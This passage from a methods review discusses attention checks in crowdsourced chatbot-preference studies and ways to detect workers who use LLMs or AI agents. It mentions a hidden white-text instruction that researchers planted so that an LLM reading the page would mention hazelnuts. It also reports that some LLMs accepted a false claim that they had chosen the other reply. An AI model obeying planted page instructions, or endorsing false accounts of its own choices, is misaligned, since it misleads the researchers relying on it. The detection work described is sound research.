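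A rule can also be too lenient. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) removed workers who failed at least four of eight attention checks. If each check had two possible answers, 36% of workers who guessed would pass. The rule removed nine of the 115 workers, although the study had admitted only people with a 100% approval rating.

These figures apply to workers who choose at random between two buttons. With a tie button, someone who clicks all three equally often passes two gold pairs only 11% of the time. A worker who always clicks left will fail one of two gold pairs if the better reply is on the left in one and on the right in the other. A worker who always picks the longer reply will pass every time if the better reply is always longer, so the researcher should make the better reply shorter in about half the gold pairs.

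### Gold pairs in use

In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) asked 310 Prolific workers which of two arguments for banning single-use plastics was more persuasive. Each worker judged ten ordinary pairs and two gold pairs, which set a top-ranked argument against a deliberately degraded one. The survey paid $4, plus a $1 bonus for getting both gold pairs right, and 292 workers (94.2%) earned the bonus.

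The 18 failures give a rough upper limit on how many guessers passed. A guesser fails the check of two gold pairs 75% of the time, so if all 18 were guessing, there were about 24 guessers in total, and the six who passed would be 2% of all workers who passed. The true figure is probably lower, since some of the 18 may have been careful workers who made a mistake.

Yet workers who had passed agreed on only 56.0% of the ordinary pairs. Removing six remaining guessers would raise this to about 56.2%, so random clicking explains almost none of the disagreement. Most of it probably reflects differences in taste, although workers who followed a fixed habit could also have passed.

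The same study suggests that the gap between an LLM judge's scores is a poor guide for choosing gold pairs, which need an obvious winner. Workers agreed 58.3% of the time on the 16 pairs of arguments with the largest gaps, and 58.4% of the time on the pairs with the smallest. It is safer to damage one of the replies on purpose, then test the pair on a few people known to be careful.

*Measuring Human-AI and AI-AI Teams in Multi-turn Layout Creation* (Virdi and Pu, 2026) used easier gold pairs. Its 19 raters looked at a target web page layout and chose which of two attempts was closer to it. The study mixed five gold pairs, each with a strong attempt beside an empty one, into 50 ordinary pairs. Raters had to get 70% of the gold pairs right, or at least four of the five, and all 19 did. A guesser would have about a 19% chance of passing, so the group as a whole was clearly not guessing. But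 a rater can reject an empty page at a glance, so passing is good evidence that a rater looked at the screen and much weaker evidence that they compared two real attempts.

One gold pair is rarely enough to catch careless judges. In *The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025), Prolific workers saw two online discussions side by side and picked the one that people had written. The study first turned away anyone who failed two simple questions. Each remaining worker then judged six pairs, plus one attention test, and the researchers excluded 46 of 251 participants for failing the checks. A guesser passes a single two-way test half the time. If the 46 were all guessing, a similar number of guessers probably stayed in, making up more than a fifth of the remaining sample. Bouleimen and colleagues suspected that people were not always reading carefully, and asked them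 to write a comment on each discussion to engage them.

Researchers can also base a gold pair on what the worker has already told them. *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (Amster, Akirav and colleagues, 2025) first asked Israeli participants how they would divide a public budget, then had them choose between pairs of alternative budgets. The gold pairs were based on each participant's stated ideal, so they had a right answer even though the subject was a matter of opinion. Across 82 polls, 1,778 of 3,408 sets of responses passed. If every failure came from guessing on two gold pairs, 64% of the sets would have been guesses. It seems more likely that many people found columns of percentages hard to compare, in which case the check removed honest participants too. In a study of chatbots, a worker who has asked for a vegetarian recipe could compare one that fits the request with one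 that contains chicken.

A simpler alternative is to tell the worker what to click. *eTracer* (2026) placed an instruction such as "please select B for this sentence" in each of three blocks of tasks, and one of 31 participants failed. The correct answer is unambiguous, so a careful reader is unlikely to fail. However, because the instruction looks nothing like an ordinary reply, a worker who skims may notice it and go on skimming.

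### Gold pairs in a conversation

Gold pairs are easy to add to a study of finished transcripts. The flaw should appear in the middle of the conversation, because a worker who reads only the last reply will miss it. A transcript in which one model suggests meat in the third turn to a user who has said they are vegetarian is a better test than one that ends in gibberish. Honest workers may also miss such a flaw, so the researcher needs to measure how often they do before excluding anyone.

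Live conversations leave less room. In HUMAINE, each session contained a single comparison, and a gold pair would have required a second conversation. Researchers in this position could instead give a small, random share of workers a deliberately broken model as one of their two. That would not reveal which of the other workers were careless, but it would give an estimate for the whole study. Guessers prefer the broken model half the time, so if ties are not allowed and careful workers never prefer it,

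share of guessers = 2 × share who prefer the broken model

If 4% of these workers choose the broken model, about 8% are guessing. Mistakes by careful workers would make this estimate too high, and habits such as choosing the longer reply could make it too high or too low.

### Showing the same pair twice

Repeated pairs can be used to check attention as well as to set bonuses. Swapping the sides the second time catches workers who always click left and many who guess, but not those who always pick the longer reply.

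The main difficulty is that honest people change their minds. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of replies again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Their choices were less stable when they had called a reply only "slightly better", so the researchers tested their models only on pairs in which people had called one reply "much better".

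A threshold that looks reasonable can therefore exclude most honest workers. If a study requires matching answers on eight out of ten repeated pairs, a careful worker who matches 68% of the time will fail about two times in three. A researcher would need about 60 repeated pairs, which few people would sit through, to pass no more than 5% of guessers and fail no more than 10% of careful workers like this.

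The 68% comes from only ten people, and three days is a long gap. Workers should match their earlier answers more often when a pair is repeated in the same session, but partly because they remember what they clicked. In the human tests for *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), different people judged the two orders of each pair, to rule out memory. This measures how far people agree, but it cannot show whether a particular worker was paying attention.

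Stability also depends on the question. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people who rated how similar two replies were gave stable answers when they rated the pair again after a substantial delay with the order reversed. The study also included pairs of identical replies, which should get the highest similarity score, and 46 of 48 ratings of these pairs did. A preference study with a tie button could use the same check, since "tie" is the only sensible answer for identical replies. Without a tie button, the study could only use identical replies to see which side a worker favours.

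In preference tasks, the best pairs to repeat are those where the worker first reported a strong preference. Reversing a strong preference ten minutes later is better evidence of careless judging than reversing a slight one. Even then, one reversal should count for little.

### Too fast to have read

A timing check flags workers who answer faster than anyone could read. The researcher sets a minimum time by dividing the number of words on the screen by a very high reading speed. Two replies of 200 words each take about 100 seconds to read at an ordinary 240 words a minute and 40 seconds at 600, so a worker who chooses after ten seconds has not read both in full.

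A worker who answers quickly may still have judged honestly, if the first line showed that one reply misunderstood the question. Virdi and Pu's raters took a median of 3.0 seconds per judgement, yet pairs of raters agreed 89% of the time on the ordinary pairs. A five-second minimum would have flagged more than half of those judgements. The raters were comparing simple layouts, which are much quicker to take in than text, so a minimum time has to be based on the material being judged, not copied from another study.

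Many researchers instead set one time limit for the whole session. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) had Prolific workers rate five replies each and excluded anyone who finished in under five minutes. The remaining workers took a median of around ten minutes. The study also used two attention checks and looked for signs of rushing in the answers. Together with the time limit, these checks removed about 25% of the people recruited. Using more checks also means wrongly flagging more careful workers. If three independent checks each wrongly flag 5% of careful workers, together they will flag about 14%.

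A minimum completion time can also exclude nobody. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) announced in advance that it would exclude submissions completed in under four minutes, and received none. Four participants still failed a separate check on the quality of their responses. The study recorded other signs of speed but did not automatically exclude people for them, which is sensible when the proportion of careful participants who work quickly is unknown.

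Prolific defines an exceptionally fast submission as one completed three standard deviations below the mean time. This limit often has no effect, because a few very slow participants usually inflate the standard deviation. If a study takes 15 minutes on average with a standard deviation of five, for example, the limit is zero minutes. The rule makes sense as protection against unfair rejections, but a researcher deciding which data to analyse needs a different limit.

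A slow answer is weak evidence of careful judging, because the worker may have left the page open while doing something else. In a live conversation, recording the time spent on each turn is more useful than recording only the total, because a worker who reads the first replies and skips the rest can still have a normal total. Timings should also account for typing and for the time the models take to generate text.

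### Always the same side

If the researcher assigns the models to the left and right at random, a careful worker should pick each side about half the time. The chance of picking the same side in all n comparisons is

2 × (1/2)^n

A careful worker has about a 0.2% chance of picking the same side in all ten comparisons, so flagging everyone who does this would wrongly flag about two of 1,000 careful workers. With only five comparisons, the chance is 6.25%, or about 62 workers, which is far too many. Flagging workers who pick one side at least nine times out of ten would catch a few more careless people, but it would also flag about 2% of careful workers.

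Some attentive people also lean slightly towards one side. If a worker has a 55% chance of picking the left, the chance of ten identical choices rises only to about 0.3%, so the check will rarely flag someone for a mild bias. But a worker who clicks randomly or alternates between sides will pass, and the check is useless in a study with one comparison per worker.

The same method works badly for length, because some careful workers prefer longer replies. Choosing the longer reply ten times in a row justifies checking a worker's timing and answers on gold pairs, but not excluding the worker.

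### Questions about the replies

Comprehension questions test whether a worker understood the instructions or read the text. For a conversation about dinner, the researcher might ask which model suggested coconut milk. If each question has four options, a worker who guesses will answer one question correctly 25% of the time and two questions correctly about 6% of the time.

Workers judging the same transcripts can all answer the same comprehension questions. In a live study every conversation is different, so in practice another LLM would have to write new questions immediately, and a badly written question would make a careful worker look careless. Comprehension questions also test memory unless workers can scroll back, which would let them find the answers without having read the conversation first.

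Asking a check question after the vote keeps the question from influencing it. A question about coconut milk asked beforehand draws the worker's attention to a detail they might not have cared about, which could change their vote.

### HUMAINE's live monitor

The checks so far mostly take place after the worker has finished. In HUMAINE, Petrova and colleagues also tried to improve the conversations as they happened. Their GPT-4o mini monitor flagged one-word messages, repeated pasting, sudden jumps between unrelated topics, and attempts to game the system. Flagged participants received feedback and were removed after three warnings.

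The monitor led to the removal of less than 1.6% of the sample, or at most about 375 people. This counts only people who kept going after two warnings. Others may have improved after one or two warnings, which is an advantage over a check that only discards data afterwards. But some could have learned to write messages that look engaged without reading the replies any more carefully.

The monitor's biggest gap is that it doesn't check the judgements themselves. Someone could type three sensible questions, ignore both answers and click "A better" five times without writing anything the monitor would flag. A low removal rate is therefore evidence that most participants wrote acceptable messages, but it is little help in estimating how many chose carefully. An LLM that analysed the transcripts afterwards gave 94.8% of the conversations a middling or high score for engagement, but it also assessed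 the conversations rather than the votes.

The monitor could also flag honest participants. "Yes" is a natural reply to a model's question, and people often change the subject with chatbots. Giving three warnings instead of one reduces the harm from these mistakes. Researchers copying this design should review a sample of the warnings by hand to learn how often they are wrong, and should add a separate check on the votes.

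### The switched choices

Asking workers to explain their choices seems to fill this gap, because a random click should be hard to justify. *Aligning to Illusions* tested how informative these explanations are by secretly switching some of the workers' choices.

The 50 Prolific workers each judged 20 pairs of short chatbot replies. After ten of these choices, a new page showed one of the two replies and asked the worker to explain why it was better. Six times this was the reply the worker had picked, and four times it was the rejected reply, under a heading that said the worker had picked it. The page did not label the reply as A or B, and workers could not look back at the other one.

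Workers pointed out only 18 of the 200 switches (9.0%), and 39 of the 50 workers pointed out none of their four. LLM raters sorted the reasons by what they referred to, in two rounds with manual checks.

| What the written reason contained | Reasons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that this was not the worker's choice | 18 | 9.0% |
| Details from the reply the worker had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
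| Details from the rejected reply on the screen | 42 | 21.0% |
| Only general praise | 71 | 35.5% |

In one of the 42 cases, a worker chose an explanation of why people associate the planet Venus with Lucifer. The page then showed the other reply, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the worker praised its "specific and accurate information".

The 91% of judgements in which workers did not object to the switch were not necessarily careless. The 69 reasons that drew on the original choice suggest that those workers had read and remembered it. Some workers may have noticed the switch and assumed that the website had a fault. Overall, 40% of the workers showed some awareness of the switching, including nine who never objected but described it in a questionnaire at the end. If the researcher had used the switches as an attention check and excluded everyone who did not object to any of the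 four, only 11 workers would have remained.

The 42 reasons based on the wrong reply are stronger evidence against the idea that a written reason proves attention. If honest workers can give specific reasons for a choice they did not make, someone who clicked at random can do the same by reading the reply on the next page and praising it. The reason then shows that the worker read one reply after choosing, but the study needed them to read two before choosing. Researchers also cannot sort good reasons from bad by length or time, because the reasons for unnoticed switches did not differ from the genuine ones on either measure.

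Even a sincere reason for a choice may be wrong. *Aligning to Illusions* describes an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice.

The experiment is limited because its replies were at most 500 characters long and the workers had not written the questions. Someone who has just spent 15 minutes talking to two models would probably notice the wrong conversation sooner. Many studies also keep both replies on the screen, which would make a switch obvious. These differences affect how often people notice a switch more than the main problem, that a worker can invent a reason after the fact.

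Researchers can learn more from a worker's written reason by asking for a comparison, such as one thing the losing model did better. The worker then has to read some of both responses, though not necessarily before voting. The extra writing also makes workers more tempted to use a chatbot, and detecting chatbot text takes separate methods.

### Why a language model passes

All these checks are designed to detect missing effort, but an LLM can do the work that a careless worker skips. It can process both replies in full, follow an instruction to select B, answer questions about the text and write a detailed reason. Xu and Malkin note that LLMs can handle typical attention and comprehension checks, arguably better than people can. In tests for *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026), AI agents sometimes failed attention checks, and different models struggled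 with different parts of them. But a worker who pastes the text into a chatbot and clicks the answer by hand can handle the parts of the page that would confuse an agent.

Gold pairs give little protection because they have to be easy enough for almost every careful person to answer correctly. Repeated pairs have a similar weakness. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) had LLM judges compare each pair of texts twice, with the order reversed. The small model Gemma-3-4B was almost entirely indecisive when the texts were close in quality, but its judgements on clearer pairs were good enough to produce a ranking comparable to those of much more consistent models. A researcher who repeats only clear pairs, to be fair to honest workers, therefore also chooses the pairs on which an LLM is most likely to be consistent.

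An LLM may look more careful than a person. Bamberger and colleagues found that their LLM judge agreed with the majority of workers on 72% of pairs, compared with 65% for the average worker. With only 50 pairs, the difference could be due to chance. Still, a rule that keeps the workers who agree most with the majority could favour those who let a chatbot choose.

*Aligning to Illusions* also ran a version of the switching test on 15 LLMs, telling each one that it had chosen the other reply. Nine of them accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time. This test was easier than the workers' because each model's first answer was still in its input. When the researcher removed the reasoning from that answer, leaving only the choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. But a worker's chatbot would normally keep the whole exchange, so asking about an earlier choice is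 unlikely to reveal that the worker used one.

Timing checks do no better, since copying two conversations into a chatbot and waiting for its answer can take as long as skimming them. To detect AI use, researchers have to add checks designed for it. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* combined 16 pass-or-fail checks with two measures of timing to cover cases ranging from a person who uses a model for a few answers to an agent that completes the whole survey.

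Strict effort checks can also raise the share of LLM-assisted judgements among the remaining data. Suppose 1,000 workers include 890 careful people, 100 guessers and ten who let a chatbot choose, and the chatbot gets every gold pair right. Requiring five correct answers out of five would leave about 689 careful workers, three guessers and all ten chatbot users. The chatbot users' share would rise from 1.0% to 1.4%.

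## Detecting LLM help from text and behaviour

In a multi-turn study, workers type messages to the models and sometimes a reason for their choice. If a chatbot wrote any of this text, the wording or how the worker entered it may show this. However, this is only indirect evidence about how the worker chose the winner.

### What a browser can record

A script on the study page can log which keys the worker presses, what they copy and paste, where they click, and when they leave for another tab. It can't record what they do in the other tab, so every event has more than one possible explanation.

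| What the script records | How LLM help could cause it | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Copying text from the page | The worker gave it to a chatbot | Looking up a word or checking a fact |
| Pasting text into the page | A chatbot wrote the text | Moving in a draft from another program |
| Few keystrokes for the length of the text | The text came from elsewhere | Dictation or autocomplete |
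| Leaving the tab | The worker consulted a chatbot | Reading a message |
| A long answer in very little time | The worker did not compose it | Dictation, or a draft prepared earlier |

The rules on pasting should be looser for the chat box than for the box for written reasons, since pasting a document into a chat is normal. A long paste into the reason box is much more suspicious, because workers don't need an outside document to explain why they preferred one model. They might paste a quote from one of the replies, but the script can recognise it because it has the conversation.

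### Two copy-and-paste rules

Xu and Malkin recorded these events for all 250 participants (150 on Prolific and 100 on MTurk) who took their 2025 drone survey or one of its three variants. They reviewed every response and its log by hand, then wrote rules to match the cases they found suspicious.

A single copy or paste was too common to mean much, since 30.7% of the 199 participants who were able to copy and paste did so at least once. The researchers instead suspected LLM use if a participant did either of the following:

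- copied text from the survey and pasted in text from outside it, counting only passages of at least ten words
- pasted text at least once per open-ended question

The first rule describes someone who takes a question to a chatbot and brings back an answer, and the second covers people who may have given the chatbot the questions in some other way. The pasted text itself occasionally provided stronger evidence. One participant pasted the words "Ask ChatGPT", which come from a pop-up in ChatGPT's interface, but deleted them before submitting, so they appeared only in the log.

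The survey ended by asking participants whether they had used an LLM, and assured them that their answer would not affect their pay. Anyone who said yes also counted as a suspected user.

On the ordinary survey, these criteria flagged four of 50 people on Prolific (8%) and 41 of 49 on MTurk (83.7%). The samples are small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 3% to 19% for Prolific and 71% to 92% for MTurk, but chance cannot explain the gap between the platforms.

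When asked whether they had used an LLM, nobody on Prolific admitted it. On MTurk, 19 people (38.8%) did, but the copy-and-paste rules had already flagged 17 of them, so the question added only two suspected LLM users. It was far more effective with the commercial AI agents that Xu and Malkin tested later, which reported LLM use in 61 of the 63 surveys they completed. The question takes seconds to answer, so it is worth including even if it only catches agents.

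Suspected LLM users' answers also differed in length and content. When the survey asked how drone operators should handle people's data, suspected users wrote a median of 31 words and everyone else wrote 12. Asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected users chose a scientist or technologist, most often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with one of the other 153 participants. Researchers could put a similar question at the end of a preference study, but they would have to check how current models answer it, because typical answers change with each release.

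Two researchers also rated how likely each response was to come from an LLM. They agreed fairly well, at 0.72 on a scale similar to kappa. The rules had flagged 80% of the responses that the researchers suspected. The researchers accepted 11 flagged responses as human and suspected six that the rules had not flagged.

### Tab switches, clicks and speed

Tab switching was a poor signal on its own. Xu and Malkin tried flagging everyone who left the page at least as many times as there were open-ended questions. This agreed with their main criteria for 79.9% of participants, but its F1 score was only 0.545.

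An F1 score combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged people who are suspected users, and recall is the share of suspected users who get flagged. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score is 1 for a perfect rule and falls towards 0 if either measure is poor. The published figures imply that the tab-switching rule flagged 42 people, of whom 24 were suspected users and 18 were not, and missed another 22 suspected users. Its precision was therefore 57% and its recall 52%. Its accuracy of 79.9% looks better only because most participants were not suspected users. A rule that flagged nobody would have been right 76.9% of the time.

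Suspected LLM users averaged 71.8 mouse clicks and other workers 69.1, so click counts did not help detect LLM use. A minimum completion time would not have caught the suspected users either, because they took a median of 607 seconds and the others 372, although this difference was not statistically significant.

Suspected users also did worse on a multiple-choice comprehension question, with 67.4% answering correctly compared with 90.9% of the others. Every chatbot the researchers tried answered it correctly, so the researchers suspect that these participants used a chatbot for the writing but clicked through the multiple-choice questions without much thought. If workers in preference studies do the same, a pasted reason may indicate a careless vote even when the worker chose the winner without a chatbot.

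That interpretation is confounded by platform, because 41 of the 46 suspected users were on MTurk, compared with only eight of the other participants. Comparing suspected users with everyone else therefore mostly compares MTurk with Prolific, and MTurk workers may be slower or less accurate for reasons unrelated to LLMs.

### No ground truth

The more basic limitation is that the study had no ground truth about which participants used an LLM. The F1 score of 0.545 measures how well tab switching reproduces the researchers' criteria, which in turn reflect their suspicions about the same data. The measures also overlap, since pasting in outside text usually means leaving the tab.

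Xu and Malkin tried to get confirmed cases of LLM use in a pilot by randomly assigning 88 students to use an LLM or not. Unlike online workers, the students didn't browse other websites during the survey, and some pasted in answers several paragraphs long without shortening them.

The 83.7% is therefore the share of people who behaved suspiciously or admitted LLM use. Errors in the rules could hardly explain the gap of 76 percentage points between the platforms, but they could easily change Prolific's lower figure. If the rules wrongly flagged 5% of honest people, two or three of the four people flagged on Prolific would be false positives.

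### Counting keystrokes

A more direct test is whether the worker could have typed the answer. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (2026) describes a script that flags participants who paste text or press too few keys for the length of their answer. The researchers used it in three studies with 928 people on Prolific between May and July 2025, then compared each flagged participant's keystrokes with the final text by hand. They confirmed the flags for about 9% of all participants, or roughly 84 people, even though the studies had tried to deter AI use.

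This manual comparison is good evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of writing style. Forty keystrokes cannot produce a 400-character answer unless some of the text came from elsewhere. But the comparison doesn't show where that text came from, and the paper describes the answers as consistent with AI assistance "or other forms of outsourced responding". It also covered only people the script flagged, so the 9% does not include any LLM users the script missed.

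The confirmed participants outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations, yet their answers to questionnaire scales were less consistent. This fits the pattern Xu and Malkin suspected, in which careless participants use a chatbot for written answers but click through the rest themselves. Everyone in this study was on Prolific, so a difference between platforms cannot explain the result. Confirmed participants were also more than twice as likely to share a location with someone else in the study, which may mean some used proxies.

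The 9% is close to the 8% from the drone survey and well above Sehgal and colleagues' 1%, which covers every kind of study. Researchers who require written reasons should probably expect a rate nearer to 8 or 9% in the written reasons, though not necessarily in the votes.

### Why short messages are hard to classify

Researchers who recorded no behaviour can still run the text through a classifier. Some classifiers measure how predictable each word is to a language model, since LLM writing tends to be more predictable than human writing. Others learn the differences from examples of both.

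Both approaches combine many weak clues, and a short message contains few of them. If each word were an independent clue, the random error in their average would shrink with the square root of the number of words, so the error would be about four times as large for a 30-word message as for a 500-word essay.

The best classifiers are very good on long passages. The research group Epoch AI tested June 2026 versions of three commercial classifiers on 495 human passages of about 500 words. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, and Originality.ai flagged 4%. All three caught at least 99% of AI passages written from a simple prompt but missed 10–18% of a harder set. A classifier that flagged none of the 495 human passages could still have a false-positive rate of about 0.6%.

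Performance on short texts varies much more between products. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) compared the same three companies' classifiers. They found that Pangram still worked well on texts under 50 words but judged GPTZero and Originality.ai unsuitable for texts that short. An open-source classifier did little better than chance on most kinds of text, regardless of length.

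In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) tested six other detectors on real survey answers from before 2020 and on LLM versions of those answers. They measured each detector's AUROC, the chance that it gives a random AI answer a higher score than a random human one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

When an LLM wrote the whole answer from the question alone, the best detector on each of the three surveys scored between 0.81 and 0.93. The best scores fell to between 0.64 and 0.74 when an LLM only polished a person's answer. This drop may matter less in a preference study, because polishing leaves the worker's question or opinion intact. When an AI agent filled in the whole survey imitating a particular respondent, the best scores from each test averaged 0.61.

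A detector has more text to work with if it can use all the messages in a conversation together. Zhou and Rui (2026), in *Utterance-level Detection Framework for LLM-Involved Content Detection in Conversational Setting*, ran the detector Fast-DetectGPT on dialogues with GPT-4o. It was right 52% of the time on single messages and 76% on whole dialogues. Their own detector, trained on over 80,000 dialogues, improved from 88% after one round to about 98% after four.

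Their detector would need considerable changes to work in a preference study. It classifies the person who replies and gives less weight to the one who opens the conversation, but here the worker opens it and an LLM always replies. Any detector that reads the whole transcript will find AI text every time, so researchers have to extract the worker's messages first. People may also write to a chatbot in a clipped style quite unlike the human conversations in the training data.

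Asking a chatbot whether a person or an AI wrote an answer can produce many false positives. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (Zhang, Katoh and Pei, 2025) tested this method on answers that averaged about 14 to 33 words. Four of its seven surveys dated from 2021, before ChatGPT, so any answer flagged there was almost certainly a false positive. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrongly flagged 6% of these answers on average, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o each flagged over 40%.

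Comparing answers with examples from LLMs produced fewer mistakes. Zhang, Katoh and Pei had four LLMs answer each question in advance and measured how closely each participant's answer resembled any of theirs. A strict similarity threshold of 0.9 flagged 0.16% of answers from 2021 and 2.12% of those from 2023 and 2024. A looser threshold of 0.7 was useless because it flagged more of the older answers (11.0%) than of the newer ones (9.7%). In a preference study, this method could work for opening messages on an assigned topic. It would take more work for written reasons, because the examples would have to refer to each worker's own conversation.

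### Using all of a worker's answers

Wang and colleagues had more success detecting agents by ignoring the wording and comparing each respondent's answers with one another. The agents filled in more optional boxes than people did, wrote answers that varied less in length, rarely wrote just a word or two, and stayed slightly closer to the question.

The method needs only a few responses from people who certainly did not use AI. For each of these four features, the researchers take the median among those people and the typical distance from it. A respondent's score is the largest of the four values of

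±(respondent's value − median) / typical distance

The sign is plus if AI tends to have higher values than people and minus if it tends to have lower ones. Suppose variation in length has a median of 0.67 among people, with a typical distance of 0.10 from that median. A respondent with much more even answers, at 0.33, scores 3.4 on that feature.

With five reference responses, this raised the average AUROC for agents from 0.61 to 0.75. With the threshold set to flag 5% of honest people, it caught 27.7% of agents, compared with 12.0% for the best existing detectors. With the threshold set to flag 1%, it caught 15.5%. It missed most agents at both thresholds, and results were worse when respondents had answered fewer open-ended questions.

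A worker who sends six messages and writes a reason provides about as much material as a short survey. But the length of a chat message depends partly on the models' previous replies, so researchers would need reference conversations from the same study, which they could collect from a small supervised group.

### Prolific's detectors and its guarantee

Prolific has two detectors, which it calls authenticity checks and describes in *Introducing authenticity checks* (Haycraft Mee, 2026). The check for free text uses 15 kinds of behaviour, such as pasting and switching tabs, rather than the wording. Haycraft Mee, writing for Prolific, reports that 98.7% of the check's flags are correct and that it wrongly flags 0.6% of genuine answers.

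The other check looks for AI agents on any type of question and made no mistakes in Gordon's test of five agents. It has since been used on more than a million submissions and flagged 0.04% of them, so its false-positive rate in real studies is at most about 0.04%. The flag rate doesn't show how many agents the check missed.

Neither check is an easy fit for a preference study. Prolific's *What are authenticity checks?* advises researchers not to use them in studies that require participants to use LLMs, and a conversation with two models requires this. The free-text check needs one question per page and works less well on very short answers, so it would suit a written reason of several sentences on its own page much better than a live chat. Both checks run only in certain survey software, so a study on a custom website would have to move its final questions into that software.

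Researchers who run a study on their own website could record mouse movements. In Gordon's test, people averaged 85 movements per page and most AI agents made six to ten. Mouse tracking caught 94% of the agents and passed 96% of the people, but researchers have to set the threshold separately for each study. Visual illusions caught every agent but wrongly flagged 29% of people.

Prolific gives the double refund for responses from agents as credit towards future studies, not cash, according to *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?*. The guarantee covers eligible studies published after 31 March 2026, but excludes researchers in Italy, Spain and Brazil. It is more lenient than the advice on the checks, because it lets participants use AI tools for support as long as no agent completes the study for them. A researcher planning a preference study should ask Prolific which rule applies.

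Prolific gives the refund only if its own agent check gives the submission the lowest rating. Flags from the free-text check do not qualify, and neither does any other evidence a researcher finds. Prolific says it excludes other methods because they often wrongly flag people. Since Prolific pays nothing for agents the check misses, the guarantee is not evidence that few agents go undetected.

### How often a flag is right

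A detector's published accuracy is not the chance that a flagged worker used an LLM. That chance also depends on how common LLM use is in the study. If a share p of workers use an LLM, and the detector catches a share s of them and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then

share of flags that are right = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

The share of a detector's flags that are correct depends on how many workers use an LLM. Suppose a detector catches 90% of LLM users and wrongly flags 2% of honest workers. In a study of 1,000 workers where 1% use an LLM, it catches nine of the ten users but also flags about 20 of the 990 honest workers, so only about 31% of its flags are correct. If 30% use an LLM, it catches 270 of the 300 users and wrongly flags 14 of the 700 honest workers, so about 95% of its flags are correct.

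The table applies the formula to three detectors. For Prolific's free-text check, it uses Prolific's stated false-positive rate of 0.6% and its earlier statement that the check catches about four in five AI-assisted responses. In the last row, the percentages at the top are the share of respondents who are agents.

| Detector | Right at 1% use | Right at 10% use | Right at 30% use |
|---|---|---|---|
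| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 2% | 31% | 83% | 95% |
| Prolific's free-text check (80%, 0.6%) | 57% | 94% | 98% |
| Agent method of Wang and colleagues (15.5%, 1%) | 14% | 63% | 87% |

On these figures, Prolific's 98.7% would hold only if about 36% of the answers were AI-assisted. If only 1% were AI-assisted, more than four in ten of the flagged workers would be honest. That is slightly fewer than in the earlier example about withholding pay, which assumed a 1% false-positive rate.

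Checking each message separately flags more honest workers by mistake. If a classifier wrongly flags 2% of messages from honest workers and its errors are independent, about 11% of honest workers who send six messages will have at least one flag. Classifying all of a worker's messages together and counting one result per worker is safer.

Flagging workers only when two checks agree can greatly reduce false flags. If two independent checks each catch 90% of LLM users and wrongly flag 2% of honest workers, requiring both catches 81% of users and wrongly flags only 0.04% of honest workers. If 1% of workers use an LLM, about 95% of those flagged by both checks would be LLM users. But real checks are seldom independent. For example, an honest worker who drafts a reason in another program will switch tabs and paste the text, triggering both the tab-switching and pasting checks.

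Two checks may detect different things. Rilla and colleagues hid an instruction in white text on their page that would lead an LLM to mention hazelnuts. Sixteen participants (1.6%) mentioned them, but only two of the 16 also had a suspicious score on reCAPTCHA, Google's test for bots. If the researchers had excluded only people who failed both checks, they would have kept the other 14, although honest participants had no reason to mention hazelnuts.

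### Privacy and consent

A keystroke log can contain more than the worker meant to share, such as a sentence about an illness that the worker typed and then deleted. A log of pasted text may include something the worker pasted by accident. This is a risk in preference studies because people often ask chatbots about their health.

Before workers agree to take part, they should know that their behaviour will be recorded. Xu and Malkin's consent form stated that the researchers would record participants' IP addresses, what they typed, where they clicked and how they moved the mouse. Xu and Malkin recommend that other researchers disclose any such recording, and accept that some may prefer to collect less data.

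WU Vienna advises researchers to record only typing patterns in keystroke logs, never sensitive content, and to check methods that use IP addresses against EU data protection rules. The advice on keystroke logs conflicts with the most informative methods, since the "Ask ChatGPT" evidence came from saving the pasted text itself. A reasonable compromise is to have the script process the text in the worker's browser and save only the number of keystrokes, the length of each paste, whether the pasted text came from the conversation, and whether it contained a phrase from a chatbot's interface.

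Using a commercial classifier means sending workers' writing to another company, which the consent form should also cover. Rilla and colleagues also object that these products may fail on new models and lack transparency, which makes it hard to explain to a worker why a classifier flagged them. They warn that audio and video recording, though effective, also raises privacy concerns.

On a second page, *What are authenticity checks?*, Prolific promises workers that the checks examine how they complete a study, not what they write. A flagged worker gets a warning. Repeated flags can lead to a temporary ban from studies, and support staff cannot lift or shorten the ban. Workers can dispute a rejection, and a member of staff reviews the case before Prolific puts an account on hold because of flags.

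Because of these consequences, researchers should use the checks only where they suit the task. Someone who pastes their own email into a chat, or quotes one of the models in their reason, is doing what the study intended, but their log may look the same as that of a worker who had a chatbot help with their answers. Prolific suggests messaging the worker when a result is mixed, since a short explanation may settle it. Researchers can avoid many of these cases by telling workers in advance which boxes they may paste into.

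## Detecting LLM help when the only answer is a choice

A click on "Model A" contains no words for a classifier to examine, yet ChatGPT supplied bounded responses in about half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found. Researchers mostly spot LLM help by its wording. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 researchers who had seen LLM-generated answers in their free-text studies reported the signs they noticed, most often an AI-like writing style (64%) and overly fluent or generic text (43%). Clicks can show only the less common signs, such as close similarity between workers (32%) and resemblance to known LLM output (30%).

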